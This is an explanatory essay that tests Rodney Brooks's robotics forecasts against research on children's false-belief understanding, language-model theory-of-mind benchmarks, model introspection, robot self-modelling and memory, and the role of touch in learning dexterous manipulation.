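*Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?* (Onishi and Baillargeon, 2005) challenged the idea that children start to understand false beliefs at around four. Infants watched an actor hide a toy in one of two boxes, and the toy then moved to the other box without her seeing. They looked longer when she reached into the box where the toy really was, as if they had expected her to act on her outdated belief. Two years later, Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that 17 of 20 two-year-olds looked in advance towards the place where someone with a false belief would search.

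If infants can do this, three-year-olds may fail the spoken task because they cannot yet suppress what they know, rather than because they lack the concept. Perner and Ruffman (2005), in *Infants' Insight into the Mind*, offered a simpler explanation. Infants might have learned the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without having any notion of belief.

Many later attempts to repeat the results failed. Kulke, von Duhn and colleagues (2018), in *Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?*, repeated four influential tests based on where people look before something happens. Only one reliably gave the original result, and it stopped doing so when they removed flaws in its design. Crivello and Poulin-Dubois (2018) could not reproduce the result of a version in which 18-month-olds help a mistaken adult.

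The most damaging failed replication came from a team that included Southgate and Csibra themselves. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) showed the original films to 160 two-year-olds for *A Two-Lab Direct Replication Attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*. Only about half of the children looked to the right place, even when the person in the film had a true belief. The method did not get toddlers to predict the person's actions, so it could not show whether they understand beliefs.

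ManyBabies 2, a project in which dozens of laboratories with opposing views worked out a method together, therefore began with a simpler question. It tests whether toddlers look differently when a character has seen where something went than when the character has not. A positive result would show only that toddlers keep track of what others have seen.

The infant evidence is thus much weaker than it looked in 2007, though this doesn't prove that infants lack the ability. Nobody disputes that six-year-olds have it, so the standard in Brooks's table stands either way, but the dispute affects the likely route to a machine that meets it. Brooks argues that engineers should build some abilities in rather than leave everything to learning. Evidence that infants can track beliefs before they can speak would be a good argument for building this one in. If children acquire it between three and five,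 mostly through talk with other people, learning looks more promising.

### What an observer could check in a robot

The studies of children suggest a practical test. The ages in this table are when most children tested in Western countries succeed.

| Behaviour | Age in children | What to do with the robot | What would not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises itself | About 2 | Stick something on it unnoticed, then let it pass a mirror | A program that scans its own casing for marks |
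| Shares attention | About 1 | Point to one of several still objects, then see whether it points out something you have missed | Turning towards movement |
| Helps without a request | 18 months | Drop one thing by accident and throw another away | Picking up both |
| Allows for a false belief | 4 to 5 | Move someone's keys while they are out, and watch what it does when they return | A correct answer to a well-known story |
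| Allows for a belief about a belief | 6 to 7 | Tell two people the same news separately, then ask what each expects the other to do | Assuming that everyone knows what it knows |
| Remembers its own past | About 4 | Days later, give it a task at which it once failed | Reciting a log and repeating the mistake |
| Prepares for its own future | About 4 | Show it a problem, then offer the missing tool later in another room | Acting only when reminded |

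Most of these checks need no special equipment, and observers could run them in an ordinary home over several weeks. They should vary the details each time so that nobody can train the robot for a particular script. Six-year-olds should go through the same situations, because they don't always succeed either, and the robot only has to do about as well as they do. If the "or" in Brooks's row is read literally, a robot that matched the children on the four middle rows, which concern other people, would prove him wrong.

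Even experts' impressions are a poor substitute for such checks. In *Flesh and Machines*, Brooks (2002) describes Jim Lynch, who designed the electronics of a robot doll called My Real Baby. When a prototype on his desk cried for its bottle, Lynch hurried out to find one, and only then realized that he could have switched the doll off. Brooks adds that we "do not stay fooled for long", which is a good reason to give the observers weeks rather than minutes.

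### Does understanding need a body and a history?

If a robot passed every check, some philosophers and roboticists would still deny that it understood anything unless it had developed the ability by living in a body. Others would say the right behaviour is enough, however the machine acquired it.

Brooks supports the first view with a thought experiment. Someone who knows no Korean has a Korean dictionary written entirely in Korean. They might work out some meanings, because they already know the human world it describes. An alien who had never encountered that world could not work out any. On this view, words get their meaning from perception and action, so a machine that has only words is in the alien's position. The argument is strongest against a machine with no link to the world. It is much less clear how rich the link has to be, and whether a camera would be enough or the machine would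 also need hands and years of using them.

Alan Turing, whose work in the 1930s laid the foundations of computer science, considered both routes in his 1948 paper *Intelligent Machinery*, which Brooks discusses in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*. Turing imagined replacing a man part by part with cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and mechanical hands, all controlled from a distance by an enormous computer. He called this probably the "sure" way to build a thinking machine, but dismissed it as too slow and impractical. He proposed starting instead with a brain that had more or less no body, which could work on games, learning and translating languages, cryptography and mathematics. Brooks observes that several of these subjects made up much of AI's first decade.

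Turing's reasons were practical, and he did not claim that a machine without a body would be unable to understand. Two years later, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. That paper is the usual starting point for the view that behaviour is enough, though Brooks thinks Turing meant the game as a rhetorical device and not as a benchmark. Turing had not given up on bodies. According to *Child Machines* (Proudfoot, 2017), he suggested that researchers pursue two approaches, one of which was to give a machine the best sense organs money can buy and teach it English as one would teach a child.

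The best-known objection to relying on behaviour comes from the philosopher Ned Block. His *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an imaginary machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the next line. It would pass Turing's game without thinking, so how a machine produces its behaviour matters. But nobody could build Block's machine, because there are far too many possible conversations to store. A real robot that coped for weeks with situations its makers had not foreseen would have to be working something out. Block's case is therefore a reason to vary the checks, and it leaves open whether the machine needs a body.

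*Language and Theory of Mind* (Schick, de Villiers and colleagues, 2007) tested 176 deaf children on false-belief tasks. Those with deaf parents, who had signed with them from birth, did as well as hearing children. Those with hearing parents, who usually had much less early conversation, were behind, even on tasks that required little language. Both groups had bodies that could act on the world, so a body is not enough for a child to understand false beliefs at the usual age. Children with severe spinal muscular atrophy may never crawl or walk, but they generally develop normal intelligence. This shows that a mind needs much less physical action than a typical toddler gets. It doesn't show that a mind needs no body, because these children still see, feel and get hungry.

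This evidence suggests that a child's understanding of itself and others depends more on its history, especially its history with other people, than on having limbs. Turing suggested something similar in 1948, when he wrote of a "cultural search" in which people learn mostly from those around them. Brooks says he based his work on that idea and on embodiment for 25 years.

Engineers can also copy a machine's history, unlike a child's. If one robot spent six years in a family and came to understand people, its makers could load its memories and software into a second robot. The second would have no past of its own but would behave just like the first. Anyone who thinks understanding requires a personal history has to say that only the first robot understands people, which is hard to defend when both would do the same things for the same internal reasons. More plausibly, a history matters because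 of what it leaves behind in the system, in which case there could in principle be another way to produce the same result.

Brooks doesn't hold the strict version of the first view. In *Flesh and Machines*, he agrees with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus that human ways of acting depend closely on having a body, but rejects Dreyfus's claim that machines could never match them. In 2018 Brooks wrote that machines might achieve the four childhood competences by copying humans or in quite different ways, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. His case for a body is thus mostly a claim about which route will work, and a machine that reached a six-year-old's understanding by another route would prove it wrong.

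## Do language models and robots have any of that understanding?

Large language models, which learn mainly from text, are the obvious candidates for another route to that understanding. Brooks's forecast is about a robot, but if a language model already understood people as a six-year-old does, the remaining problem would be to give it a body.

### Stories about mistaken people

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and know, and to use this to predict what they will do. In early 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, suggested that language models might have acquired it as a by-product of training. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that in his first results GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from late 2022, scored 93% on false-belief tasks, about as well as a nine-year-old.

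The same model did far worse under stricter rules. In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, Kosinski (2024) counted a task as solved only if the model got all eight of its stories right. In one story a character has a false belief, in three closely matched stories the belief is true, and the other four are reversed versions of these. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the 40 tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, which Kosinski compared to six-year-olds' performance. A model that guessed between two answers each time would solve about one task in 256, so luck does not explain either result.

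Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation, because a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the tasks from scratch, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). The comparison with children is looser because their scores come from past studies, which did not require them to get eight versions right.

Ullman (2023) had meanwhile shown, in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, how easily the early successes broke down. In one standard task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, and the question is what she believes it contains. Ullman made the bag transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, but left the wrong label on.

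| | Opaque bag | Transparent bag |
|---|---|---|
| What Sam can see | Only the label | The label and the popcorn |
| Correct answer | Chocolate | Popcorn |
| A model that works out what Sam can see | Chocolate | Popcorn |
| A model that has learned to repeat the wrong label in stories like this | Chocolate | Chocolate |

When the bag is opaque, a model can answer correctly whether or not it tracks what Sam can see. GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "chocolate" when the bag was transparent, so its success on the original story was no evidence that it tracked what Sam could see.

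But the failure has more than one possible cause. A model might be able to represent Sam's beliefs and still not infer that someone who looks at a transparent bag knows what is in it. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) reports that models did better when the text spelled out such inferences. That suggests a gap in their common sense about seeing rather than in their grasp of belief. The distinction matters to psychologists but much less in practice, since a robot with either problem would misjudge what Sam knows.

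*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) recounts Kosinski's objection that Ullman chose only two of the 40 tasks and wrote eight new stories that GPT-3.5 failed. The objection is fair as a point about how common the failures were, but some newer models failed too. *A T-o-M test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude 3 Opus answered the transparent bag story correctly, while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 did not. One human reader admitted to thinking of the same wrong answer, "chocolate". Results on altered stories therefore need a human score for comparison, and a pass means less each year because models can now learn from the stories and the arguments about them on the web.

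### Harder questions

A false-belief story covers only a small part of what a child understands about people. On *ToMBench* (2024), which has eight kinds of task, GPT-4 beat people on false beliefs but was more than ten percentage points behind them overall. The cognitive psychologist James Strachan and his colleagues also tried a wider range of tests that year, and GPT-4 did as well as people or better on indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025). Some models from 2023 beat children aged seven to ten on simple false beliefs, but their accuracy fell when one character had to reason about what another believed.

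*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field from October, concludes that models have since caught up with people on static tests, in which they read a story and answer questions. It also reports some evidence that models internally represent what a character believes separately from what is true in the story, and that these representations can affect their answers. According to IEEE Spectrum, critics of Kosinski's study suspected that models rely on "shallow heuristics", and this evidence counts against that suspicion. But the overview calls the link between these representations and planning actions brittle, and adds that it often depends on explicit activation.

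Whether a robot acts on what it can predict about people matters more to Brooks's forecast than whether it answers questions about them correctly. A robot that can predict your son will look for his coat in the wrong cupboard, but lets him search there for ten minutes, doesn't understand him as well as his sister, who would tell him he was looking in the wrong place.

### Acting on what someone believes

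Several recent papers therefore test what a machine would do about a person's mistake. For *MindPower*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) made videos of 590 scenes in simulated homes. In one, Alice leaves an apple on the kitchen table, David puts it in the fridge while she is out, and Alice comes back and walks around looking for it. A helpful robot would go to the fridge, open it, take out the apple and bring it to her. The model has to work out from the video that Alice is looking for the apple and where she wrongly believes it is, then list the robot's actions.

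Human participants got 26% of the actions right, against 2.9% for GPT-4o and 2.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human score is low because the scoring compares each list of actions with one that annotators wrote, and there is usually more than one sensible way to help. The models were scored the same way, so people probably were much better than them, though some of the gap may come from the format of the answers. Three of the weaker models scored zero because they mostly produced commands such as "identify" or "scan", which the simulator could not carry out.

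When a man in a wheelchair tried to reach a distant cup, GPT-4o answered that he wanted to open the refrigerator. Zhang and colleagues think that models rely on what people typically do in a kitchen and give too little weight to what this person is doing. They also had GPT-4o grade the reasoning behind each answer for consistency and for helpfulness from the robot's point of view. It gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.6 out of 10 and the human participants 8.2, although Gemini's actions were right only about a tenth as often as theirs.

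A good helper must also know when not to help. Toddlers, for example, mostly do nothing when an adult throws something down on purpose. In *MindHelper* (2026), a simulated robot has to stay silent as long as a person's false belief does no harm, and fetch an apple only once the person cannot find it.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most demanding of these tests. Two or more software agents, each run by a language model, share a simulated house. Each agent knows things the others don't, may enter only some of the rooms and can send only a few messages. For instance, one agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only its partner can reach that cabinet. Juneja and colleagues first ran each task with all private information revealed to every agent, and discarded the task if the agents still failed. Failures in the real test should therefore come from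 how the agents handle who knows what.

At the end, each agent also answers questions about what the others know. The 300 tasks are divided into a standard set and a hard set. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed and of questions answered correctly for four of the seven models.

| Model | Standard: tasks | Standard: questions | Hard: tasks | Hard: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
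| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |

None of the seven models completed any hard task in all three attempts, though on average they answered 45% of the questions about those tasks correctly. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often state what a partner knows but cannot reliably use it.

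The standard set makes that conclusion less secure, because both Gemini models were better at doing its tasks than at answering its questions. The hard set was bound to contain tasks that models do badly, since nine in ten of the examples given to the program that wrote it were tasks that models had already failed. Its questions also seem easier, because all seven models answered more of them correctly than in the standard set. The size of the gap between knowing and doing therefore depends partly on how the tasks were created.

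The low scores for action are harder to dismiss. In 37 of 40 failures that the researchers examined, the agents had made a mistake about who knew what. In one case, an agent told its partners which cabinet to use only after they had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one. A six-year-old might well make that mistake too. The paper gives no scores for people, so we can't tell from this test how far the models are behind a child. Newer models have come out since.

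### Robots that work with people

Roboticists have long wanted robots to have this ability. In 2002, Brian Scassellati, a former student of Brooks's, published a plan for giving a humanoid a theory of mind. According to *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026), people in the field generally regard the plan as the first systematic attempt to bring models of child development into robotics.

In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) tested whether a physical robot arm could work out what a person wants. The person and the robot built a structure together out of coloured pieces. Each had a picture of how it should look from their own side and could not see the other's. The robot had to infer the person's picture from their moves and remarks.

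It began with four possible pictures and gave each a probability of 25%. A language model predicted what the person would do if they had each picture, and compared the predictions with what they actually did. The update follows Bayes' rule:

new probability of a picture ∝ old probability × chance of the observed move if the person has that picture.

If a move is three times as likely with the right picture as with any of the other three, the probability of the right picture rises from 25% to 3/(3 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 50%. A second such move would raise it to 75%.

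Pairs finished in 5.2 steps on average with this inference switched on and 6.4 without it. The difference is in the expected direction, but there were only five participants, all graduate students, and everybody finished in both conditions. The participants may also have done much of the coordinating, since two language-model planners building together in simulation succeeded in only six of ten attempts.

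The robot arm also had a much easier problem than a child does. Its designers gave it the four goals the person might have, and it never had to deal with someone who was mistaken about the world.

*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the false-belief task. The robot keeps two maps of a house, one of where it has found objects and one of where a person probably believes they are. When it sees the person, it estimates which way they are facing and what they could see, then updates the person's map. If the person goes out of view, the robot works out a likely path and the objects they would have passed. It can then tell someone about to cook which of the items they need have moved.

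In a simulated house where most objects had moved while the owner was out, the robot estimated where the owner believed each object was, with an average error of about 36 centimetres. That is usually accurate enough to predict which room someone will search. But the owner was a program with perfect eyesight that updated its beliefs by the same rules as the robot, whereas real people overlook things in plain view and forget what they have seen. Kolb and colleagues also ran the system on a physical robot, a Stretch, but only as an unscored demonstration. A proper test would need data on what people in a representative home or workplace know about their surroundings, which they report nobody has yet collected.

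Here the designers supplied most of the understanding of belief by deciding that the robot should keep a separate map for the person. *BeliefNest* (2025) reports that a similar idea worked in simulation: agents with a tool for representing other agents' beliefs correctly predicted what a mistaken agent would do. These results fit Brooks's view that engineers should build some abilities in. But locations are probably the easy case, since it is much less obvious how to map what someone believes about a friend's intentions.

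Other robots offer help without any such inference. *When May I Help You?* (2026) describes an escape-room experiment in which NICO, a child-sized humanoid that runs on GPT-4o, works with two people. After 90 seconds without interaction, the more active version asks how they are getting on and whether it can help. This may well be useful, and it looks considerate, but choosing when to offer requires only a timer.

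*Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) cites other work on correcting people's false beliefs and attempts to repeat established human tests with social robots. But neither the robot arm nor the Stretch was scored on what it did when a real person was mistaken, the result that would bear most directly on Brooks's row.

### What a model can report about itself

The row also covers a robot's idea of its own existence. A language model's answers about itself are weak evidence that it has such an idea, because its training text includes many descriptions of language models and its makers train it to give certain answers. Useful experiments therefore test whether a model can report facts about itself that it could not have learned from that text.

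In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a habit without naming it. One model saw only multiple-choice questions about money in which the chosen answer was the riskier one. When later asked to describe its attitude, it called itself bold and inclined to take risks. A model trained on cautious choices described itself as cautious, so this kind of training does not make every model call itself a risk-taker. Models trained to write insecure computer code likewise reported that their code was insecure.

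In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested the objection that the model only learned a pattern that any careful observer could have described. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model did better, even though both had trained on the same record of its behaviour. In one comparison, it was right nearly half the time, while the second was right about a third of the time. The advantage held for simple tasks but disappeared for more complicated ones.

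In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produces inside a model, injected that pattern at another time, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, made by Lindsey's employer Anthropic, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best setting. In 100 runs with nothing injected, it never reported an injected thought. Injection also did not make it answer yes to unrelated questions, so it had not simply become more likely to say yes.

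These studies make it hard to argue that a language model only repeats its training text when it describes itself. But the abilities are narrow, and in Lindsey's experiment the model missed four out of five injections. The abilities also concern what the model is doing or tends to do. A six-year-old knows such things about themselves too, but also knows that they were once a baby, broke a cup last week and will turn seven in March.

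### A robot's model of its own body

Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, has worked for two decades on robots that learn what their own bodies are like. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that started without a model of how its parts fitted together. It made a movement, measured how its body tilted, and generated several models of itself that could explain the result. It then chose the next movement for which the models' predictions differed most, which let it discard bad models quickly. Once it had a good model, it used that model to work out how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised the model and found another way to move.

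Later versions learn from camera images. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, surrounded a robot arm with five cameras and had it move at random for about three hours. A neural network learned to predict whether the arm's body would fill a given point in space when its joints were at given angles. The predictions were accurate to about 1% of the arm's workspace. The arm used them to plan movements around obstacles, and to detect damage and adapt to it. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2025), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, achieved similar abilities using short videos.

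Read literally, Brooks's phrase "any real idea about its own existence" might apply to such a robot, because it can tell its body apart from everything else, predict what its body will do and detect when something is wrong with it.

But the network models the arm's geometry, and nothing in it represents the arm as something that existed yesterday, that other people can see or that somebody could switch off. Recovery from injury does not require awareness of the injury either. Brooks writes in his 2017 essay that badly injured insects carry on with whatever parts still work and do not appear to notice the injury, whereas an octopus protects the place where it hurts. He also describes a woman with brain damage who could post letters through a slot at various angles but had no experience of seeing the slot and could not describe its angle. Her brain used information about the slot to guide her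 hand without her being aware of that information. A robot's body model could likewise guide its movements without the robot being aware of its body.

A child who reaches up for the sticker after seeing the film has connected what happened earlier with itself now. A robot's model of its arm doesn't provide that connection, because it doesn't represent the past. With a camera and a memory added, the robot might reach for the sticker, but it would still need something to connect its past states with its present one.

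### From one day to the next

A language model's most immediate memory is its context window, the text (and often images) it can use when producing its next words. It can refer back to something from an hour earlier in the same conversation. A new conversation normally starts with an empty window, and anything that no longer fits in the window stops affecting the model's output.

Developers get around this with software that saves facts or summaries from earlier sessions, searches them later and puts the relevant ones into the context window. NICO, the robot in the escape room, receives its memories this way, as extra input to the language model. A robot with such notes could greet you by name next week and ask about your knee. It could also pass an easy version of the test in which a machine meets a task it once failed, provided its notes record what went wrong. But the robot remembers only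 what the software saved, whereas a child who has struggled with a stiff drawer pulls harder next time without needing a written record.

Only further training changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Companies usually do this in separate runs and then release a fixed version, so conversations with users do not change the model. Engineers could retrain it every night, but training on new material can overwrite old abilities, and the model would also learn any mistakes or malicious content in that material. In January Brooks acknowledged that people are working on continuous updating and on a memory for events, but thought the work "has a ways to go yet".

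Robots often remember for much shorter periods. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops neural networks for controlling robots, has reported that a recent model has 15 minutes of memory, enough for a robot to keep track of which cupboards it has searched or whether it has wiped the table. The children in the locked-box experiment also waited 15 minutes before they chose the key. A robot with this memory could still remember the box when offered the key, but it would also have to work out that the key would be useful in the other room. It would need a stored note to remember the box the next morning.

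Kolb and colleagues built a robot that has a small part of the understanding Brooks wants. It compares the house it remembers with the one it sees and detects what has moved. But someone has to tell it when an object enters or leaves the house, and the simulated episodes lasted about a minute.

The ingredients of an ongoing existence are available separately, but making them work together for months is a harder problem. Brooks's prediction about a mouse-level system is probably the easiest of his open predictions to overturn early, since it requires only "an AI system" and not a robot. But a chatbot with good notes and nightly training might still fall short of a mouse, which can learn from things nobody would think to write down.

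### Would a language model in a robot meet the condition?

If engineers put a current language model into a capable humanoid robot and gave it notes that lasted for years, it would correctly answer most questions about people with mistaken beliefs. It could also tell you that it was a robot, when it arrived in the house and what it had done the day before.

There is a serious case that this would meet Brooks's condition, because the robot would display some of both kinds of understanding in his row. The models' internal representations of belief make it less plausible that they merely match words. Poor teamwork doesn't prove that understanding is missing. An adult who forgets to tell a colleague that a meeting has moved still knows what a false belief is, and we would blame the lapse on attention or planning.

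That defence would be stronger if the models lapsed only occasionally, but they failed about 95% of the time on the hard household tasks. If an adult nearly always failed to tell colleagues what those colleagues needed to know, we would start to doubt how much that person understood, even if their written answers were good. And Brooks's standard is a child who lives among people and uses what it knows about them all day.

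The robot's account of itself would come largely from other people's writing about AI, its makers' instructions and its own notes. Betley and colleagues showed that some of it can come from other sources. To test whether this robot's account does, observers could ask about things that only its own history could have taught it, then check whether its answers affect what it does.

They should not rely on their impressions. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that most people in a representative American sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and that more frequent users tended to attribute more. Perhaps people who see a mind in the program use it more. But if familiarity produces the belief, Brooks's remark that we do not stay fooled for long may not hold for machines that talk this well, and weeks with the robot would not protect them from being fooled without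 the practical checks.

On present evidence, such a robot would not understand people as a six-year-old does, because nobody has shown that it would reliably take their beliefs into account when it acts. Whether it would have "any real idea" of itself is more debatable, mainly because Brooks did not say what would count.

The gap in action may also be easier to close than a date after 2050 implies. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on about 470 of their scenes, and its share of correct actions rose from less than 1% to 15%, more than half the human score. The test scenes came from the same two simulators as the training scenes, so the model may have learned patterns specific to those simulated homes more than anything general about people. Zhang and colleagues leave trials on real robots to future work.

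## How do robots learn to use their hands, and why does Brooks say the method will fail?

Even if a robot works out that Alice wants the apple in the fridge, it still has to open the door and pick up the apple. Many developers expect robots to learn such skills from recorded examples, much as language models learned from text. Brooks thinks today's humanoids will never become dexterous this way, mainly because the recordings don't include touch.

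### From pictures and words to movements

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. A well-known example is π0.5, which Physical Intelligence published in 2025. *SimpleTouch* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) added a sense of touch to π0.5 and shows both how such models work and what touch contributes.

Engineers start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on a huge number of pictures and texts. It can connect the word "mug" with the mug in a photograph, but it has not learned how to lift one. In π0.5, this network is the backbone, and a second network, the action expert, uses what the backbone extracts from the images and the instruction to generate movements.

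Both networks then learn from recordings of robots at work, many of them made by teleoperation. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks's at Robust AI, describes the usual methods in a passage that Brooks reprints. The operator either moves one robot arm while an identical arm copies it, or wears a virtual-reality headset and steers the robot with hand controllers. The operator repeats a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times. For each moment, the recording pairs the robot's camera images and joint positions with the movement the operator chose.

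The model learns to predict a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, instead of one movement at a time. In the version by Yang and colleagues, a chunk covers about 50 steps. Longer chunks make the motion smoother and leave fewer points where a small error can lead to a larger one.

π0.5 generates its chunks by a technique called flow matching. During training, the computer takes a movement from a recording, mixes it with random noise, and asks the network which way to go from the noise to the real movement. For a mixing level *s* between 0 and 1,

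mixture = (1 − *s*) × noise + *s* × recorded movement, and the correct answer = recorded movement − noise.

Suppose the operator set a joint to 30 degrees, the noise is 10 degrees, and *s* is 0.25. The mixture is then 15 degrees, and the correct answer is 20. To produce a new movement, the robot starts with pure noise and takes several small steps in the direction the network predicts. Ten steps of 2 degrees would take this joint from 10 to 30.

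Starting from noise helps because people do the same task in different ways. If half the operators reached around a glass on the left and half on the right, a network that learned the average would drive the hand into the glass. A network that starts from noise can go around the glass on either side.

Fine-tuning continues the training on recordings of a particular job. Some developers add reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries the job itself, gets a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. This trial and error can make the robot better at the job than the person who operated it in the recordings, which rarely happens when a robot only copies. Yang and colleagues used 50 demonstrations per task, without reinforcement learning.

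The finished robot looks, computes a chunk, carries out some or all of it, and looks again. Computing a chunk took the touch-equipped model 0.62 seconds on average. A dropped object falls nearly two metres in that time, so this model could not tighten the grip quickly enough to save a slipping glass. A simpler, faster controller in the hand would have to do that.

### What the recordings leave out

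Brooks posted his essay on 26 September 2025, according to *Rodney Brooks says humanoid robots matching human skills is 'pure fantasy'* (Edwards, 2025). His first argument is that developers collect the wrong data, because video doesn't record what the hands feel. That month the humanoid company Figure had announced that it would teach its robots new skills from video of people doing everyday tasks. According to a press report Brooks cites, Tesla was having workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts or picked things up.

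Video may not even record the movements well. In Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg points out that a picture of someone doing a job doesn't show the detailed motions, and that getting from two dimensions to three is hard.

Teleoperation records the robot's own movements exactly, but Holson says there is no good standard way to pass forces at the robot's wrist back to the operator. The operator also feels nothing through the robot's fingers and can do little more with them than open and close the hand. Judging from videos, Holson estimates the precision at one to three centimetres. That is far too imprecise for threading a needle but good enough for folding towels, because cloth tolerates small errors and a camera can show whether the fingers are holding it.

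The omission has a few exceptions. *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, which Brooks wrote in May 2025, says that operators sometimes wear gloves that record the forces they apply as well as their finger movements. In the later essay, he acknowledges that some operators get a little force feedback, but calls any touch data from such set-ups very crude.

### What a hand feels

Brooks uses physiology to show how much is missing. He cites a review of work from 1979 by Roland Johansson, who has studied touch for decades at Umeå University in Sweden. The hairless skin of a hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger. There are four kinds of receptor, which differ in whether they respond quickly or slowly to a change in pressure and whether they cover a small or large patch of skin.

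Among the nerve endings, Merkel cells respond to gentle indentation and help us feel shape and texture. Meissner corpuscles detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. The deeper Pacinian corpuscles detect more distant vibrations, and Ruffini endings detect stretching of the skin. Fifteen families of neurons are involved in touch, according to an article Brooks cites on the work of David Ginty's laboratory at Harvard. Sensors in the muscles and tendons measure how far a muscle has stretched and how hard it is pulling.

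His most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from Johansson's laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numbed, although she can still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles. She repeatedly fails to pick a match out of the box, then fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table. She returns to the box, straightens the matches, gets hold of one and fumbles to turn it the right way round. She eventually lights it, taking about four times as long as before.

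A roboticist commenting on the essay as Oliver drew a different lesson from the same videos. He pointed out that the woman had relied on touch all her life, yet found a way to manage without it in about twenty seconds. He was sure that with practice she would become about as good as before. One attempt by one person can't settle whether he is right, but the videos do show that fingertip touch matters a great deal to someone who is used to having it.

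Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who has had no sense of touch since birth and has a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk and that her dexterity is plainly different from other people's. He added that nobody without touch could reach into the inside pocket of a bag, recognise the things in it and pull out the right one. That is a good answer, because the companies he criticises promise a machine that can take over manual jobs as they are. But a robot could be very useful without being able to do everything a factory worker can.

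A third reader suggested that robots could replace touch with other signals, such as ultrasound or infrared. Brooks said he didn't dispute that. He was objecting to learning from ordinary cameras alone, as Tesla and Figure had promised to do. This claim is much narrower than the one in his title and easier to test.

### Robots with and without touch

Engineers have been building touch sensors for years. *TacVLA* (2026) lists what they can measure, including pressure, sideways force, the local shape of a surface and the beginning of a slip. In one common design, a small camera sits behind a soft pad and films how the pad deforms. This records touch as a series of pictures, which engineers can store and feed to a network like any others.

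To test how much this helps, Yang and colleagues ran the same model in simulation with and without touch, 100 times on each task. On a real robot arm, they compared the touch-equipped model with the ordinary π0.5, which uses only cameras and the arm's joint positions, 20 times on each task. Every model learned from 50 demonstrations of each task.

| Task | Success without touch (%) | Success with touch (%) |
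|---|---|---|
| **Simulated** | | |
| Pull out a key | 36 | 62 |
| Put a bottle in place | 31 | 50 |
| Insert an object into a hole | 25 | 85 |
| Insert a tube | 64 | 100 |
| *Average* | 39.0 | 74.3 |
| **Real robot** | | |
| Play mahjong | 40 | 100 |
| Wipe a board | 45 | 85 |
| Pick up chips | 55 | 70 |
| Insert a USB plug | 10 | 30 |
| *Average* | 37.5 | 71.3 |

The real robot succeeded 57 times out of 80 with touch and 30 times without it. That difference is very unlikely to be due to luck. The size of the benefit is less certain, because details of the training also affect the results. For example, the ordinary π0.5 inserted the simulated tube 34% of the time, while the camera-only version in the table did so 64% of the time.

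Adding touch sensors alone does not produce the same gain. A version that received only a brief summary of each touch image, and had no practice in predicting touch, averaged 45.2% success over six simulated tasks, slightly below the ordinary π0.5's 46.3%. The effect varied widely by task. The robot became much better at inserting things, but its success at lifting a can fell from 59% to 26%. The extra signal seems to have interfered with tasks that the robot could already do fairly well by sight.

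The researchers who made these measurements had a method to promote, but their results are the best available evidence on this part of the dispute, and they support both sides. The robot failed less than half as often when it had touch sensing, so Brooks is right that cameras miss something important. But it learned to use touch by imitating demonstrations, the general method he expects to fail. If the only problem is that the data omit touch, developers can start recording it.

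### Is there enough touch to learn from?

Brooks thinks touch is hard to record. People have long been able to store speech and pictures and send them to someone far away, but he says no such technology exists for touch. He says robots therefore have no large collection of touch data to learn from, and nobody knows exactly what one should contain.

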